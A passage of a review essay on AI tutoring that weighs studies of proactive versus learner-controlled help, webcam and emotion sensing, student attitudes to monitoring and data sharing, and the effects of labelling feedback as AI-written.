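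"Agency gap" is the researchers' term for a mismatch between how much initiative an agent requires and how much a learner can manage. A novice with a reactive agent may not know what to ask, while a capable writer with a proactive one may have to answer questions that are too easy. This idea fits the comments, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Knowledge of generative AI predicted later writing scores among people who had used the reactive agent but not among those who had used the proactive one, yet a direct test found no significant difference between the two relationships.

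### Judgement: feedback that finds the mistakes

Two tutors can give feedback at the same moment but leave learners with different amounts to judge for themselves. Bauer, Richters and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of AI-generated adaptive feedback on statistical skills and interest in statistics*, studied this in a first-semester lecture at a German university. Ninety students practised reporting the results of t-tests, which compare the averages of two groups. After each of five practice tasks, half automatically received comments from GPT-3.5 Turbo on how to improve their answer. The other half automatically saw a standard expert solution, which they had to compare with their own answer.

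Afterwards, students who had received the adaptive comments rated their interest in the subject at 2.56 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.04 for those who had seen the standard solutions. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for earlier interest. The two groups' scores on three further tasks without feedback, 4.8 and 4.0 out of ten, did not differ significantly.

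Bauer and colleagues suggest that the expert solution supported autonomy because students decided for themselves how closely to compare it with their work. The AI had already made the comparison and picked out the problems in its comments. But the experiment did not measure autonomy. A simpler explanation is that the AI comments may have made students feel less competent, because most students made a fair number of mistakes and the comments repeatedly pointed them out. The researchers also didn't save the comments, so they can't rule out that inaccurate or badly worded ones reduced interest too.

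Both kinds of feedback arrived unasked, so we can't tell from the trial whether proactive feedback reduces interest. But the trial does suggest that a tutor could step in without telling the algebra student that her sign is wrong. The tutor could instead show her a correctly expanded bracket from a similar problem and let her find the difference. This would still interrupt her, but she would judge for herself what was wrong.

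### Choosing the kind of help

*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials at a high school in southwest China. The results complicate the idea that learners with the most choice end up the most autonomous. In each trial, students received AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks. The study used questionnaires to measure autonomy, which it defined as the ability to take charge of one's own learning. This differs from perceived autonomy, since a student can feel free to choose and still manage their studying badly.

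In the first trial, students had to report their homework mistakes, and the system gave those outside the control group the same problems again two and seven days later. One group received the problems with AI-written hints and the workbook's answers, and another received them with the answers only. The control group reported mistakes but got nothing back. The system was proactive in that it chose what students should review and when, although the feedback came days after the mistake. The school did not allow smart devices in classrooms, so everything was on paper.

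Among students in the top third by earlier physics scores, those with AI hints ended up 0.48 standard deviations lower in self-regulated learning than the control group, and those with only workbook answers ended up 0.97 lower. Neither group gained significantly in physics. For the bottom third, AI hints raised physics scores by 0.67 standard deviations without significantly changing self-regulation. Strong students scored lower in self-regulation even without the AI hints, so the imposed review schedule is a more likely cause than the AI. They may already have had their own ways of reviewing mistakes, which the system replaced.

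Students in the second trial decided when to ask for help. One group had full control, marking a problem and specifying whether they wanted a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice. Another group shared control with the system by marking the problem and letting the system choose the kind of help. The system based its choice on how many problems they had submitted and how recently, reducing the weight of each submission by a third for every day that passed. Both groups received feedback the next day, and a control group received none.

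| Outcome compared with the control group, in standard deviations | Full student control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, all students | −0.27 (significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Physics score, all students | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Physics score, top third | +0.38 (significant) | +0.31 (not significant) |

The loss of autonomy under full control was largest in the bottom third, at 0.38 standard deviations, and was not significant in the top third. It appeared only in answers to questions about study skills and self-management, not in students' beliefs about teachers and classmates. One possible explanation is that students with full control had to diagnose their own difficulty and received no useful feedback unless they made a clear request. Struggling students may not have known enough to do this, and those who repeatedly couldn't say what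 was wrong may have concluded that they were bad at managing their own learning.

The results do not establish that shared control is better for autonomy, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects don't differ significantly. Fewer than half of the students in either group used the system, and 107 of the 373 who joined the trial lacked the data needed for the analysis. The comparison of students in the bottom third included only 27 with full control and 36 in the control group. Neither version was proactive, because students had to submit a problem before they received help.

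### An AI that protects agency can also restrict it

Another way to help students who struggle to say what they need is to prompt them to think before they ask. ChatWise, a browser extension, analyses what a student types into ChatGPT and comments, unasked, on how the student is using it. For example, when one student asked ChatGPT for options, ChatWise told them to explain what they had already considered and what they hoped to achieve. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 18 graduate students at a European technical university did a short programming or writing task with ChatGPT, first without ChatWise and then with it. Afterwards, they worked on a better design for the extension.

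The researchers distinguish three kinds of agency. Task agency is control over how the work proceeds. Cognitive agency is control over which thinking to do oneself and which to hand over to an AI. Interaction agency is control over how the AI takes part, including when it speaks and how visible it is. An intervention can strengthen one kind and weaken another. If ChatWise makes a student plan a program before asking ChatGPT for code, the student does more of the thinking but has less say over when to move on.

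Fan and colleagues found four tensions in the students' experiences and used them to develop five design criteria. The most basic tension was between assistance and reflection. One student said ChatWise helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". But a programmer who had finished a solution, and only wanted ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error, got a red warning about relying on direct assistance. Another student followed ChatWise's advice to split a problem into steps, then got negative feedback on the requests for each step. The corresponding criterion is that guidance should take account of what the student has already done, and that the student should be able to contest the guidance.

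ChatWise commented on a prompt after the student had sent it. Three students said they were less motivated to reflect once ChatGPT had produced a solution, and 10 of the 17 storyboards drawn by students moved the feedback to before the prompt was sent. However, a compulsory pause before every prompt would take away students' control of the pace, and some wanted to develop their understanding over several exchanges. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend letting learners choose when to reflect, so that they can carry on and return to it later. They also recommend that feedback remain available. ChatWise's messages disappeared after some seconds, so one student couldn't go back to the advice when planning the next prompt.

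Students also disagreed about how visible the feedback should be. Some missed it because it vanished while they were concentrating, and others complained that it covered the text or broke their train of thought. Guidance should stay at the edge of the screen, perhaps as a small icon, until the learner chooses to open it.

The last tension was between automatic adaptation and user control. Students wanted ChatWise to recognise what they already knew, and one experienced programmer objected to explaining basic concepts in every prompt. But adapting automatically requires the software to make assumptions about what kind of learner someone is. The fifth criterion is that learners should be able to inspect and correct those assumptions, for example by setting their level of experience.

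These tensions lead to the paradox in the paper's title. An AI meant to protect agency can restrict it by deciding when, how and about what a learner should reflect. The same problem arises when a tutor withholds an answer to encourage independence. If the algebra student wants to practise setting up equations and regards the sign as a detail, a tutor that makes her work out the sign is making her do thinking she had deliberately chosen to hand over. She may need the practice, but the tutor has overruled her about what to learn, so her autonomy alone can't justify the interruption.

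The workshop is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because the participants had backgrounds in fields such as AI and interface design and the researchers asked them to identify problems. Some of the researchers had also developed ChatWise. The chat records showed students bypassing ChatWise's advice when they wanted complete code, a draft or changes to wording, but couldn't show whether the advice caused the changes in other prompts. The study proposed the five criteria but did not test whether following them would improve autonomy or learning.

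### Content, help, data and collaboration

Learners may want control over one part of a tutor and be happy to give up control over another. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist et al., 2026) distinguishes control over content, help, data and collaboration. The researchers interviewed 16 school students, aged 12 to 18, and 15 teachers in Germany about illustrated classroom scenarios. For each area, the student made the decisions in one scenario and the AI made them in another, and each scenario had a good and a bad ending. The researchers expected most participants not to have used AI-based learning systems in class, so the answers mainly reflect what people imagine they would want.

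Many students wanted to be able to depart from the AI's recommendations on content. One 16-year-old said they would be happy with easier tasks on a day when they didn't feel like working. A 14-year-old worried about software that treats a typing mistake as a lack of knowledge and moves on to the next task within seconds. But students also doubted that they would always choose well, and some wanted a teacher to guide them.

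Students generally wanted to decide when and how to get help, and preferred to get it from a teacher. A 12-year-old feared that classmates would think less of anyone who asked in front of them. Students therefore liked the idea of asking privately through the software. An unrequested message on a screen might also avoid this embarrassment, but an alert that sends the teacher to the student's desk might not. One teacher worried that arriving in response to an alert would cast suspicion on the student.

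Students and teachers disagreed more sharply about control over data. Students were willing to share information with their own teachers but not with parents or classmates. Teachers were reluctant to let students decide, and one expected struggling students to be the most likely to withhold their data. In group work, students cared more about working with people they got on with than about being matched by ability. Like the students, teachers worried that AI would miss friendships and moods, but they also worried about group members who would not contribute.

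A single autonomy score can hide these differences. The algebra student might be glad for the tutor to choose her problems, but want to decide when it comments on her work and who can see her mistakes. Letting her choose the problems would not address either concern.

In the interviews, students also said they trusted their teachers more than AI, mainly because teachers knew them as people. Many teachers expected the opposite. One thought students might accept the AI's choice of groups more readily because they would suspect a teacher of trying to keep troublemakers apart. If teachers wrongly believe that students prefer the AI's judgement, they may offer less of the help students want.

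However, the students and teachers in the study had no known connection, so it doesn't show that any teacher misjudged their own class. Students' relationships with their teachers also matter. One student said they hardly communicated with their current teacher because they didn't like them. For that student, giving the teacher more control and the AI less might not feel like an improvement.

### Bad choices and learning to choose

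The usual argument for letting the tutor decide is that learners may choose badly. Some of the students Nagashima and colleagues interviewed made this argument. A 12-year-old expected many students to pick easier work to get more free time, and a teacher described how students could collect praise by practising what they can already do. With full control, the bottom third in Dai and colleagues' second trial did not improve their physics scores significantly, and their autonomy fell.

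Poor choices about using help don't always measurably reduce learning. In Otmani and colleagues' experiment, the reactive group used their mentor far less than the proactive group but didn't learn significantly less. Some learners in the reactive group may have understood the video without help, in which case not using it wasn't a mistake.

The opposing argument is that students also need to learn when to ask for help. To learn this, the algebra student has to decide for herself and sometimes find out that she was wrong. A tutor that corrects each error at once spares her the consequences but also prevents her from learning whether she judged correctly. In Dai and colleagues' first trial, self-regulation fell among strong students, which fits this concern because the system had taken over a decision they could probably make themselves.

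Some evidence suggests that students can get better at working independently with practice. Dai and colleagues describe a one-year field experiment by Admiraal and colleagues with 432 secondary students. The version that gave students the most control improved how they planned and evaluated their work, but made them feel slightly less supported in their autonomy. A school that judged such a programme only by how students felt about it might therefore drop it even though it was working.

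The two arguments partly concern different periods. A bad choice hinders the student on today's problem, while practice in choosing may help months later. Limited choice is therefore more sensible than full control or none. Qin and colleagues review research on learner control that supports this, finding that people who know more or manage their learning well benefit more from choice, while beginners can find it overwhelming. A tutor could offer a beginner two suitable problems instead of a whole catalogue, and offer more as the student improves.

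Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the software could also explain a recommendation and ask whether the student agrees. For the algebra student, the tutor might recommend immediate error alerts but let her postpone them until the end of each problem. It could then show her how many lines she had to redo because of an early mistake, so she could reconsider the setting. This would give her a real decision, and a poor choice would lose her only a few minutes.

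It is still unclear whether students would make better choices after several weeks with such a tutor. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a tutor that makes the decisions itself, then give both groups a new task with optional help. The important measures would be whether students asked for help when they needed it and declined it when they didn't, as well as how many problems they solved.

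## What the tutor watches and how learners react

A tutor that has more information about a learner can in principle choose better moments to give feedback. If it could detect whether the algebra student was thinking or stuck during a long pause, it could interrupt only when she needed help. Some designers therefore add sensing, which means collecting signals beyond the learner's submitted work, such as gaze or facial expression. These signals reveal more about the person than written steps do and are harder to interpret.

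### From written steps to facial expressions

Written steps are the most direct evidence of what a learner understands. A tutor can infer from the −6 in the algebra student's working that the line is wrong. If she makes the same mistake in three more problems, the tutor can infer that she probably misunderstands how to multiply out a bracket after a minus sign. Both inferences fail if the tutor misreads her handwriting, and the second also fails if she knows the rule but is rushing.

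A tutor can follow a learner's typed work without a camera. Hou and colleagues' adaptive programming tutor used keystroke rhythm, code edits, program runs, error messages and its conversation with the learner. The consent screen listed these records and stated that the study used no camera or microphone, but participants had to accept all of the records to take part.

A tutor can measure precisely how long a learner goes without acting, but it has to guess what the learner was doing. A student who stops typing may be thinking, working on paper or asking a classmate for help. One simple rule counts any gap of more than 80 seconds between actions as off-task behaviour. *Understanding the Impact of Observer Effects on Student Affect* (Liu, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.46 between this rule's results and the judgements of classroom observers, which means the rule accounts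 for only about a fifth of the variation in what observers saw.

A webcam can show whether the learner is facing the screen. *IntelliEye* (Robal, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes software that checks for a face four times a second while a lecture video plays. If the face is missing for long enough and the mouse isn't moving, the software infers that the learner has stopped paying attention. This misses people who daydream while facing the screen. *Relating visual attention and learning in an online instructional physics module* (Hamed, Rebello and Munsell, 2026) combined an eye tracker, a webcam, camera glasses and screen recordings. Learners were on-screen and on-task for most of the session, but there was evidence of mind wandering. Time on-screen and on-task did not correlate significantly with improvement on the test. Software can just as easily mistake thinking for inattention, since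 the algebra student might look at the ceiling while she works out −2 times −3.

Facial expression is the least direct evidence, because the software has to name an emotion and the tutor then has to guess what caused it and whether help would change it. Ashwin, Sanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges of applying computer vision for emotion detection in educational settings* that emotion models usually learn from adult faces in controlled settings, which makes them less accurate with students in classrooms. IEEE Spectrum's *AI tracks emotions in the classroom* describes the "focus frown", a look of concentration that such software can misread. Even if the software correctly detects the algebra student's frustration, the cause may be the equation, her noisy neighbour or the tutor's last message.

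### What students say they would share

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* asked 330 students in grades 7 to 11, at three public schools in China, which kinds of data they would let an AI mathematics tutor use. Students could select any number. They were most willing to share their solution steps (74.5%) and frequent mistakes (73.0%), less willing to share time spent stuck (55.2%), and least willing to share whether they were paying attention (34.8%). Only 8.5% would share none of these. One student wrote that an AI should not try to "discover whether your personal emotions are suitable for studying".

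Li and colleagues explain this order with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. Students expect a mathematics tutor to look at their mathematics but may not expect it to watch them. In *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026), 80.0% of the university students would share their academic schedule with a study companion and 71.0% their learning preferences, but they were more cautious about personal information. It also matters who receives the data, since the German students were reluctant to share theirs with parents and classmates.

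The Chinese students were least willing to share the data a tutor would need to help them when they were distracted, which was also the help they wanted least. Only 23.0% wanted help when distracted, compared with 73.7% when they got stuck partway through a problem. Many already had their own ways of dealing with distraction, most often taking a break or listening to music. A tutor that calls a student back when she looks away might therefore interrupt the rest she needs to concentrate again.

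When the researchers asked what a tutor should do if it detected that a student was stuck, 52.4% chose small hints first, with more help only as needed. Another 24.2% wanted help only on request, 20.3% welcomed proactive reminders or assistance, and 3.0% rejected proactive intervention. Help based on this kind of data was mostly or completely acceptable to 61.3%.

The researchers then used an ordinal logistic regression to relate acceptance to four opinions about proactive help. This method estimates how the odds of higher acceptance change with one opinion while the other three stay constant. Students who expected the help to adapt to them were more accepting, as were those who expected it to be useful, though that association was weaker. Students who expected it to be annoying were less accepting. Students' answers about autonomy had no clear separate association with acceptance.

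Students may still care about autonomy despite this result. If losing control is part of what makes a message annoying, comparing students who report equal annoyance removes some of the effect of autonomy. The autonomy item also measured how important it was to preserve students' time and autonomy, and it averaged a high 3.94 out of five. A student can value her independence and still accept a tutor that she expects to respect it. All the answers also came from one questionnaire, so students who already disliked the idea may have rated it as annoying for that reason.

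The survey is also limited because the students attended boarding schools in one region and responded to descriptions of a tutor, not a working system. Some may have taken "attention" to mean eye tracking, and others something much vaguer. They also didn't have to choose between sharing more data and getting worse help, so the percentages don't show how firm these boundaries are.

### How disclosed sensing changes expectations

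Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, tested reactions to cameras more directly. They showed 132 Australian university students six short videos of a learning system and asked them to imagine using it. In each video, the system either gave an on-screen hint or announced that a teacher would soon come to help. Two videos did not mention sensing. In the other four, participants learned that the system was detecting their attention from their gaze or their emotions from their face.

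Participants rated each video on six statements about learning, such as whether the system would make learning easier, and six about feelings, such as anxiety and enjoyment. The researchers reversed the scores of negative statements, so higher averages are more favourable. When sensing was disclosed, the average fell from 3.28 to 2.51 out of five for beliefs about learning, and from 2.85 to 1.96 for feelings. The table shows the averages for each kind of help.

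| Help in the video | Beliefs about learning: sensing not mentioned | Beliefs about learning: sensing disclosed | Feelings: sensing not mentioned | Feelings: sensing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint on the screen | 3.47 | 2.73 | 3.47 | 2.21 |
| Visit from a teacher | 3.09 | 2.29 | 2.26 | 1.70 |

The researchers had expected students to prefer gaze detection because it seems less personal than reading emotions from a face. But the averages were almost identical, at 2.50 and 2.52 for learning and 1.94 and 1.97 for feelings. Participants may have reacted mainly to the idea of a camera watching them, whatever it measured.

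Participants clearly preferred the hint to the teacher's visit, with or without sensing. Sensing made the hint about as unpleasant (2.21) as a teacher's visit without sensing (2.26). Some participants feared embarrassment in front of classmates, and others objected that the system had called the teacher without asking them. One wrote, "I want to choose when I feel that I need help". Even so, students may welcome help from people. In Li and colleagues' survey, 42.0% preferred a human tutor, 54.4% would accept either, and only 3.6% preferred an AI. The German students also generally preferred a teacher's help.

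The experiment probably overstates how much of the drop comes from cameras. Everyone first saw the two videos without sensing, so some of the change could reflect the order, or participants guessing what the study was about. Those two videos also didn't explain how the system detected that a student needed help. Participants might have rated them lower too if told that the system was recording every step and pause. The experiment compares disclosed cameras with an unexplained system, so it can't show how students would rate cameras against other disclosed monitoring.

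### Ranking six concerns

After the videos, Han and colleagues showed each participant all 15 pairs of six concerns and asked which concern in each pair worried them more. The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Ernst Zermelo first described the model in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

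The model gives each concern a positive number, its strength. If concern A has strength a and concern B has strength b, the probability that someone chooses A over B is

a/(a + b).

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, for example, A wins 3/4 of the time. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 6 and 2 give the same answer. The model also predicts choices between pairs that nobody has compared. If the odds are 3 to 1 that people choose A over B and 2 to 1 that they choose B over C, the odds must be 6 to 1 that they choose A over C. Researchers find the strengths that best fit the observed choices and usually scale them to add up to 1.

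| Concern | Strength |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: no choice about whether and how the technology is used | 0.39 |
| Privacy: no control over private information | 0.27 |
| Transparency: not knowing how it evaluates attention and emotions | 0.09 |
| Learning benefit: it fails to help students learn | 0.09 |
| Accuracy: it misjudges when students need help | 0.08 |
| Fairness: it treats students unequally or unfairly | 0.08 |

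The figure of 0.39 is autonomy's share of the total strength, although Han and colleagues describe it as the probability that autonomy wins. The probability of choosing autonomy over privacy is 0.39/(0.39 + 0.27), or about 0.59, and over fairness it is 0.39/(0.39 + 0.08), or about 0.83. The raw counts are consistent with this reading, since participants chose autonomy in more than three quarters of its comparisons. Autonomy's lead over privacy is less certain, because privacy scored slightly higher when participants rated longer lists of concerns separately, at 4.14 out of five against 4.10.

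The top two concerns are far ahead of the other four, which are so close in strength that their order means little. Accuracy might have ranked higher if the comparison had represented it with a statement about the system misinterpreting participants' behaviour and emotions, rather than one about failing to determine when students need help. Participants were noticeably more worried about misinterpretation in the separate ratings.

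A single ranking also hides differences between students. One autistic participant expected the system to draw unnecessary attention to them because they often show unusual expressions and don't make typical eye contact. For that student, concerns about accuracy, fairness and privacy overlap.

### Monitoring in real courses

People often predict their own reactions badly, so learners who dislike the idea of a camera may stop disliking it once they use one. Robal and colleagues offered IntelliEye to learners in an online aeronautical engineering course for 74 days. It processed webcam video on the learner's computer and responded to inattention by pausing the lecture, ringing a bell or flashing a red border. Of the 2,049 learners whose equipment could run it, 658 (32%) switched it on at least once. This is close to the 34.8% of Chinese students who would share attention data, but the match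 may be a coincidence because the learners and systems were so different.

Few learners kept using IntelliEye. After a session with it on, learners turned it on for their next video session only 35% of the time. Only 35 people used it in three or more sessions, though many learners visited the course only a few times and so had few chances to use it. Use did not rise significantly over the 74 days. Among the 379 people who explained why they had permanently switched it off, 35% said they didn't need it, 22% said their webcam didn't work and 17% mentioned privacy. Surveys about ethical concerns can miss the possibility that learners don't find a tool useful.

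*When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning* (Meenakshi, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) studied ViBe, a compulsory learning platform in India that undergraduates used for courses in a summer internship programme. ViBe monitors learners through their webcam and microphone while they watch lectures. If it doesn't detect the right face for about two seconds, or detects a second person, it restarts the video segment. In one course, it flagged 448 students 14,529 times, with a median of 20 flags per student. The logs don't record which flags were correct.

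In a survey at the end of that course, students rated how at ease they felt while monitored at an average of 3.72 out of five. Han and colleagues' participants expected to feel far less at ease. In two other surveys, which didn't mention monitoring, 18 of 51 respondents brought it up and none objected to it in principle. One liked that having to keep the video open prevented multitasking. The complaints were about mistakes and punishments, such as a video that restarted because the student drank some water or moved their head.

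The study can't show that people get used to cameras, because nobody measured these students' attitudes before they started, and those who hated the idea may never have enrolled or may have left before the survey. Of 15 people who dropped out of an earlier course and answered an exit survey, four gave the platform's controls as their main reason. Two had problems with the camera checks, and two objected to rules about scores and playback. Students also had to finish a course to get its certificate, which gave them a reason to tolerate monitoring even if they would have declined it given the choice.

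When software records only their work, students also seem to worry more about being misjudged than about being watched. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) examined a programming course that used Provena, software that tracks how students write their code so that they can prove it is their own. Most students accepted the recording, and some were indifferent. Students' biggest concern was that the software would misjudge them. A minority felt that even trying things out was risky.

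The Provena result shows that data on steps and errors is not harmless in every setting, although Provena is not a tutor and software that can raise suspicions of cheating is bound to make students think about false accusations. The algebra student may be happy for a tutor to see her crossed-out lines but feel differently if her examiner can see them too. One experienced teacher interviewed by Nagashima and colleagues similarly thought that students' fear of AI monitoring would depend on whether they trusted their teacher.

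### Self-censorship and acting attentive

Monitoring can change what learners are willing to write. *Hidden Harms* (2022), by the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, surveyed students at schools that monitor online activity. About half were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew the school was monitoring them. Among students with a learning difference or physical disability, more than six in ten were not. About 80% of students said they were more careful about what they searched for, according to Education Week's (2022) coverage of the same research.

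These students were describing general surveillance of school devices, and the schools may have wanted them to be somewhat more careful with searches. With a tutor, the equivalent would be a student not asking a basic question because a teacher might read it. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes giving teachers short summaries of each session instead of full transcripts, partly to avoid discouraging requests for help. This is a design argument, and the effect of summaries on requests for help still needs to be measured.

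Learners can also perform for the camera. One of Han and colleagues' participants expected to "act and force myself to look more attentive", and found the idea itself distracting. A newspaper report quoted by the education blogger Jacobs describes something similar at a school whose cameras scored students' expressions and alerted teachers. A 17-year-old there said, "If you feel angry, you need to control yourself". A tutor that relies on expressions would then get less information about the students who most wanted to hide their difficulties.

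IntelliEye's results may include some of this behaviour. Early on, spells of inattention averaged 0.62 minutes for learners whose video paused, 0.45 minutes for those who heard a bell and 3.69 minutes for those who saw a flashing border. A flashing border is easy to miss for someone who has looked away, which could explain much of the difference without any acting. Robal and colleagues conclude that learners adapted to the alerts, but the software measured whether a face was visible, so learners may have adapted by staying in view of the camera. The change did not produce learning gains.

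Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that being watched changes behaviour, although the observers were people. They used records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, to compare the same middle school students on days with and without observers in the classroom. The median share of work that they classified as off-task fell from 29.9% to 27.0% when observers were present. "Gaming the system", or exploiting hints and feedback to get answers without learning, fell from an average of about 3% to 2%. Signs of frustration also fell.

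The researchers can't tell whether students were really more engaged or only hiding their feelings. But they inferred these changes from students' actions in the software, not from their faces. To game the system less, a student has to change how she answers questions, not just look interested. So at least some of the effect was probably real, if small. The study did not track how students responded as they got used to the observers, so it is uncertain whether the effect would fade.

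### Collecting less

Li and colleagues recommend data minimisation, or using the least sensitive data that will do the job. For the students they surveyed, a tutor would start with steps and errors. Attention data would need a clear justification and would stay under the student's control. Han and colleagues similarly suggest using task times and answers before cameras, and asking students at the start of a difficult task whether they want sensing on.

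How intrusive a tutor is depends on what its sensor records and what happens to the recording, so the kind of sensor is a poor guide. The calculus tutor that Kotalwar and colleagues tested used a camera but pointed it at the page. IntelliEye kept its video on the learner's computer, while ViBe saved a snapshot for instructors to review each time it raised a flag. Han and colleagues' participants worried even more about the system revealing their emotional state to teachers and others than about data breaches.

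Collecting less data can also make a tutor's help worse. Meenakshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hutt and colleagues in which prompts triggered by gaze improved attention and retention for some of the 287 high-school students. Those students used dedicated eye trackers with a teacher in the room, so the result may not apply to a webcam at home. The argument for gaze tracking is stronger when learners are reading or watching, because they produce little else for a tutor to analyse. The algebra student's sign error is already on her page. Tracking her gaze might help a tutor predict whether she was about to find the error herself, but none of these studies tested that.

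## Transparency: disclosing the AI and explaining its feedback

A learner may know exactly what a tutor records but not who wrote a message, how the software works or why the message appeared when it did. Each of these last three facts has a different use. If the algebra student knows that an AI wrote the comment on her second line, she can decide how much its praise matters to her and whether to ask a person too. If she knows how the tutor generally works, for example that it reads photos of handwriting and sometimes mistakes a plus for a minus, she can watch for its typical errors. If she knows why the comment appeared when it did, she can check the reason against her page, then fix the line or ignore the comment.

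One kind of disclosure can't replace another. An "AI-generated" label doesn't help a student decide whether a sign in her calculation is wrong, and even with a detailed reason for the comment, she doesn't know whether her teacher has seen it. Researchers have also studied these disclosures in different settings. Most experiments on disclosing the source of feedback or explaining the system in general used feedback on submitted work, while the main experiments on explaining a single message used a tutor that gave unrequested hints.

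### Telling learners that an AI wrote the feedback

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by having people rate the same feedback before and after learning its source. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with 91 psychology students at a British university in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*. Each student saw three comments on an answer to a statistics assignment. A teaching assistant wrote one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another, and Claude produced the third by revising the teaching assistant's comment. Students rated each comment's usefulness, objectivity and genuineness and guessed which ones involved AI. They then learned the source of each comment and rated them all again.

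Among the 82 students in the analysis, disclosure significantly changed only one of the nine ratings, lowering the AI comment's average for genuineness from 4.11 to 3.67 out of five. Its ratings for usefulness and objectivity did not change significantly, nor did any ratings of the other two comments. Students also judged the AI a less credible source than the teaching assistant, but rated the co-produced feedback about as credible as the assistant's.

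The wording of the AI comment hadn't changed, so students were probably reacting to the label. Their lower rating was reasonable, because the scale asked how authentic and sincere the comment was, and anyone who had imagined a human assistant choosing those words of encouragement had good reason to reconsider. Disclosure corrected a false impression, so a school shouldn't withhold it to keep ratings high, even where the law would allow that. Schools should also disclose cameras, even though doing so lowered students' ratings in the study by Han and colleagues.

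Disclosure had a broader effect in *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), a study of 472 students. Once the students knew the source, they rated AI feedback lower and preferred human feedback more strongly. They also considered AI a significantly less credible provider. The pattern held across academic levels, genders and fields of study. *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that students who failed to identify the source tended to rate AI feedback higher. Many students told the researchers that "the AI doesn't know me as a person", according to *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*, a news article from EPFL, the researchers' university.

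People may prefer human feedback because it is better, not because they are biased. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024) describes a Java programming course in which instructors' comments improved students' scores more than GPT-4's did. Students didn't know whether their feedback came from an instructor or GPT-4, so knowing the source can't explain the difference.

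The effect of an AI label on trust also varies in direction. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) reviews experiments that attributed the same feedback to different sources. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus found that people trusted the provider more when they thought it was an AI, whereas Abendschein and colleagues found that a grader presented as human seemed more competent and trustworthy. A school therefore can't assume that disclosure will lower trust, or predict by how much.

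Zhang and colleagues recommend explicitly labelled, co-produced feedback as a compromise. The label needs to describe what the person did. In the study, Claude changed every one of the assistants' comments, and a student who reads "written with AI" can't tell whether the assistant supplied the main point or only a first draft. For the algebra student, "your teacher has checked this comment" would be more useful, if it's true.

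### Labels that learners do not believe

Labelling AI feedback as human can avoid the drop in ratings, but it is dishonest and may backfire. Morris and Maes (2026) tested this in *Same Feedback, Different Source* with 148 adults who had little or no coding experience. Participants worked through a four-part tutorial on making pictures with code. After each part, Claude Sonnet 4 commented on their program, using the same instructions for everyone. One group received the comments after five seconds and another after 60 seconds, both with an AI label. A third group also waited 60 seconds, but the researchers told them that a human teaching assistant had written the comments, and revealed the deception at the end.

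Of the 50 people with the human label, 27 believed it or were unsure. They spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, 28% more than the 741 seconds of the group with equally slow AI feedback. This difference was not significant under the stricter threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for testing five outcomes. The 27 also did not write significantly longer or more complex programs. Among people given AI feedback, those who waited 60 seconds for it wrote more complex programs than those who waited five. Morris and Maes suggest that the wait may have given them time to reflect.

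The other 23 people, or 46%, did not believe the human label. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than the group that waited equally long for openly labelled AI feedback, by about 0.8 standard deviations on both measures. They also reported less interest in the task, and 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7–10% in the other groups.

Morris and Maes think that an unconvincing claim of human attention may reduce motivation more than an honest AI label does. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not whether participants believed them. They asked about belief after the tutorial, and someone who was bored by it might have skimmed the comments, written little and reported that the assistant seemed fake. Believers and disbelievers were similar in coding experience and in their opinions of AI and teaching assistants, but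 those measures wouldn't detect boredom with the tutorial. The finding that believers spent more time has the same problem. That comparison excluded disbelievers from the human-label group but kept everyone in the AI-label group, so the human-label group may have lost its least engaged members.

Even so, the experiment gives schools little reason to disguise AI feedback, since almost half the participants recognized it as AI feedback. The experiment is also relevant to the more common practice of teachers drafting comments with a language model and sending them under their own names. Students who know their teacher may more readily believe that the comments are personal, but they could also feel more let down if they start to doubt it.

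In an experiment by Vu and colleagues, 27 students in introductory computer science courses had two text conversations about what short pieces of Python code do. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same person played both. The tutor mostly responded to students' answers, but also checked in when a student had been idle for several minutes.

Students rated both tutors highly. The median rating for feeling connected to the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the supposed human and 16 for the supposed AI, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four scales. The median for how competent students felt was 10 out of 12 with both tutors. The interviews fit the idea that the label matters more for the relationship than for the instruction. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer genuine care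 or connection, and one asked why the AI had typed "haha" when it wasn't laughing.

An AI label also had advantages. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor, and one said that with the AI they could "make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge". The graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed gave a similar reason for using AI. Seven students asked the AI more explicit questions because they expected a human to infer more of what they meant. This adjustment is sensible if the label is true, but students can't make it unless they know what they are talking to.

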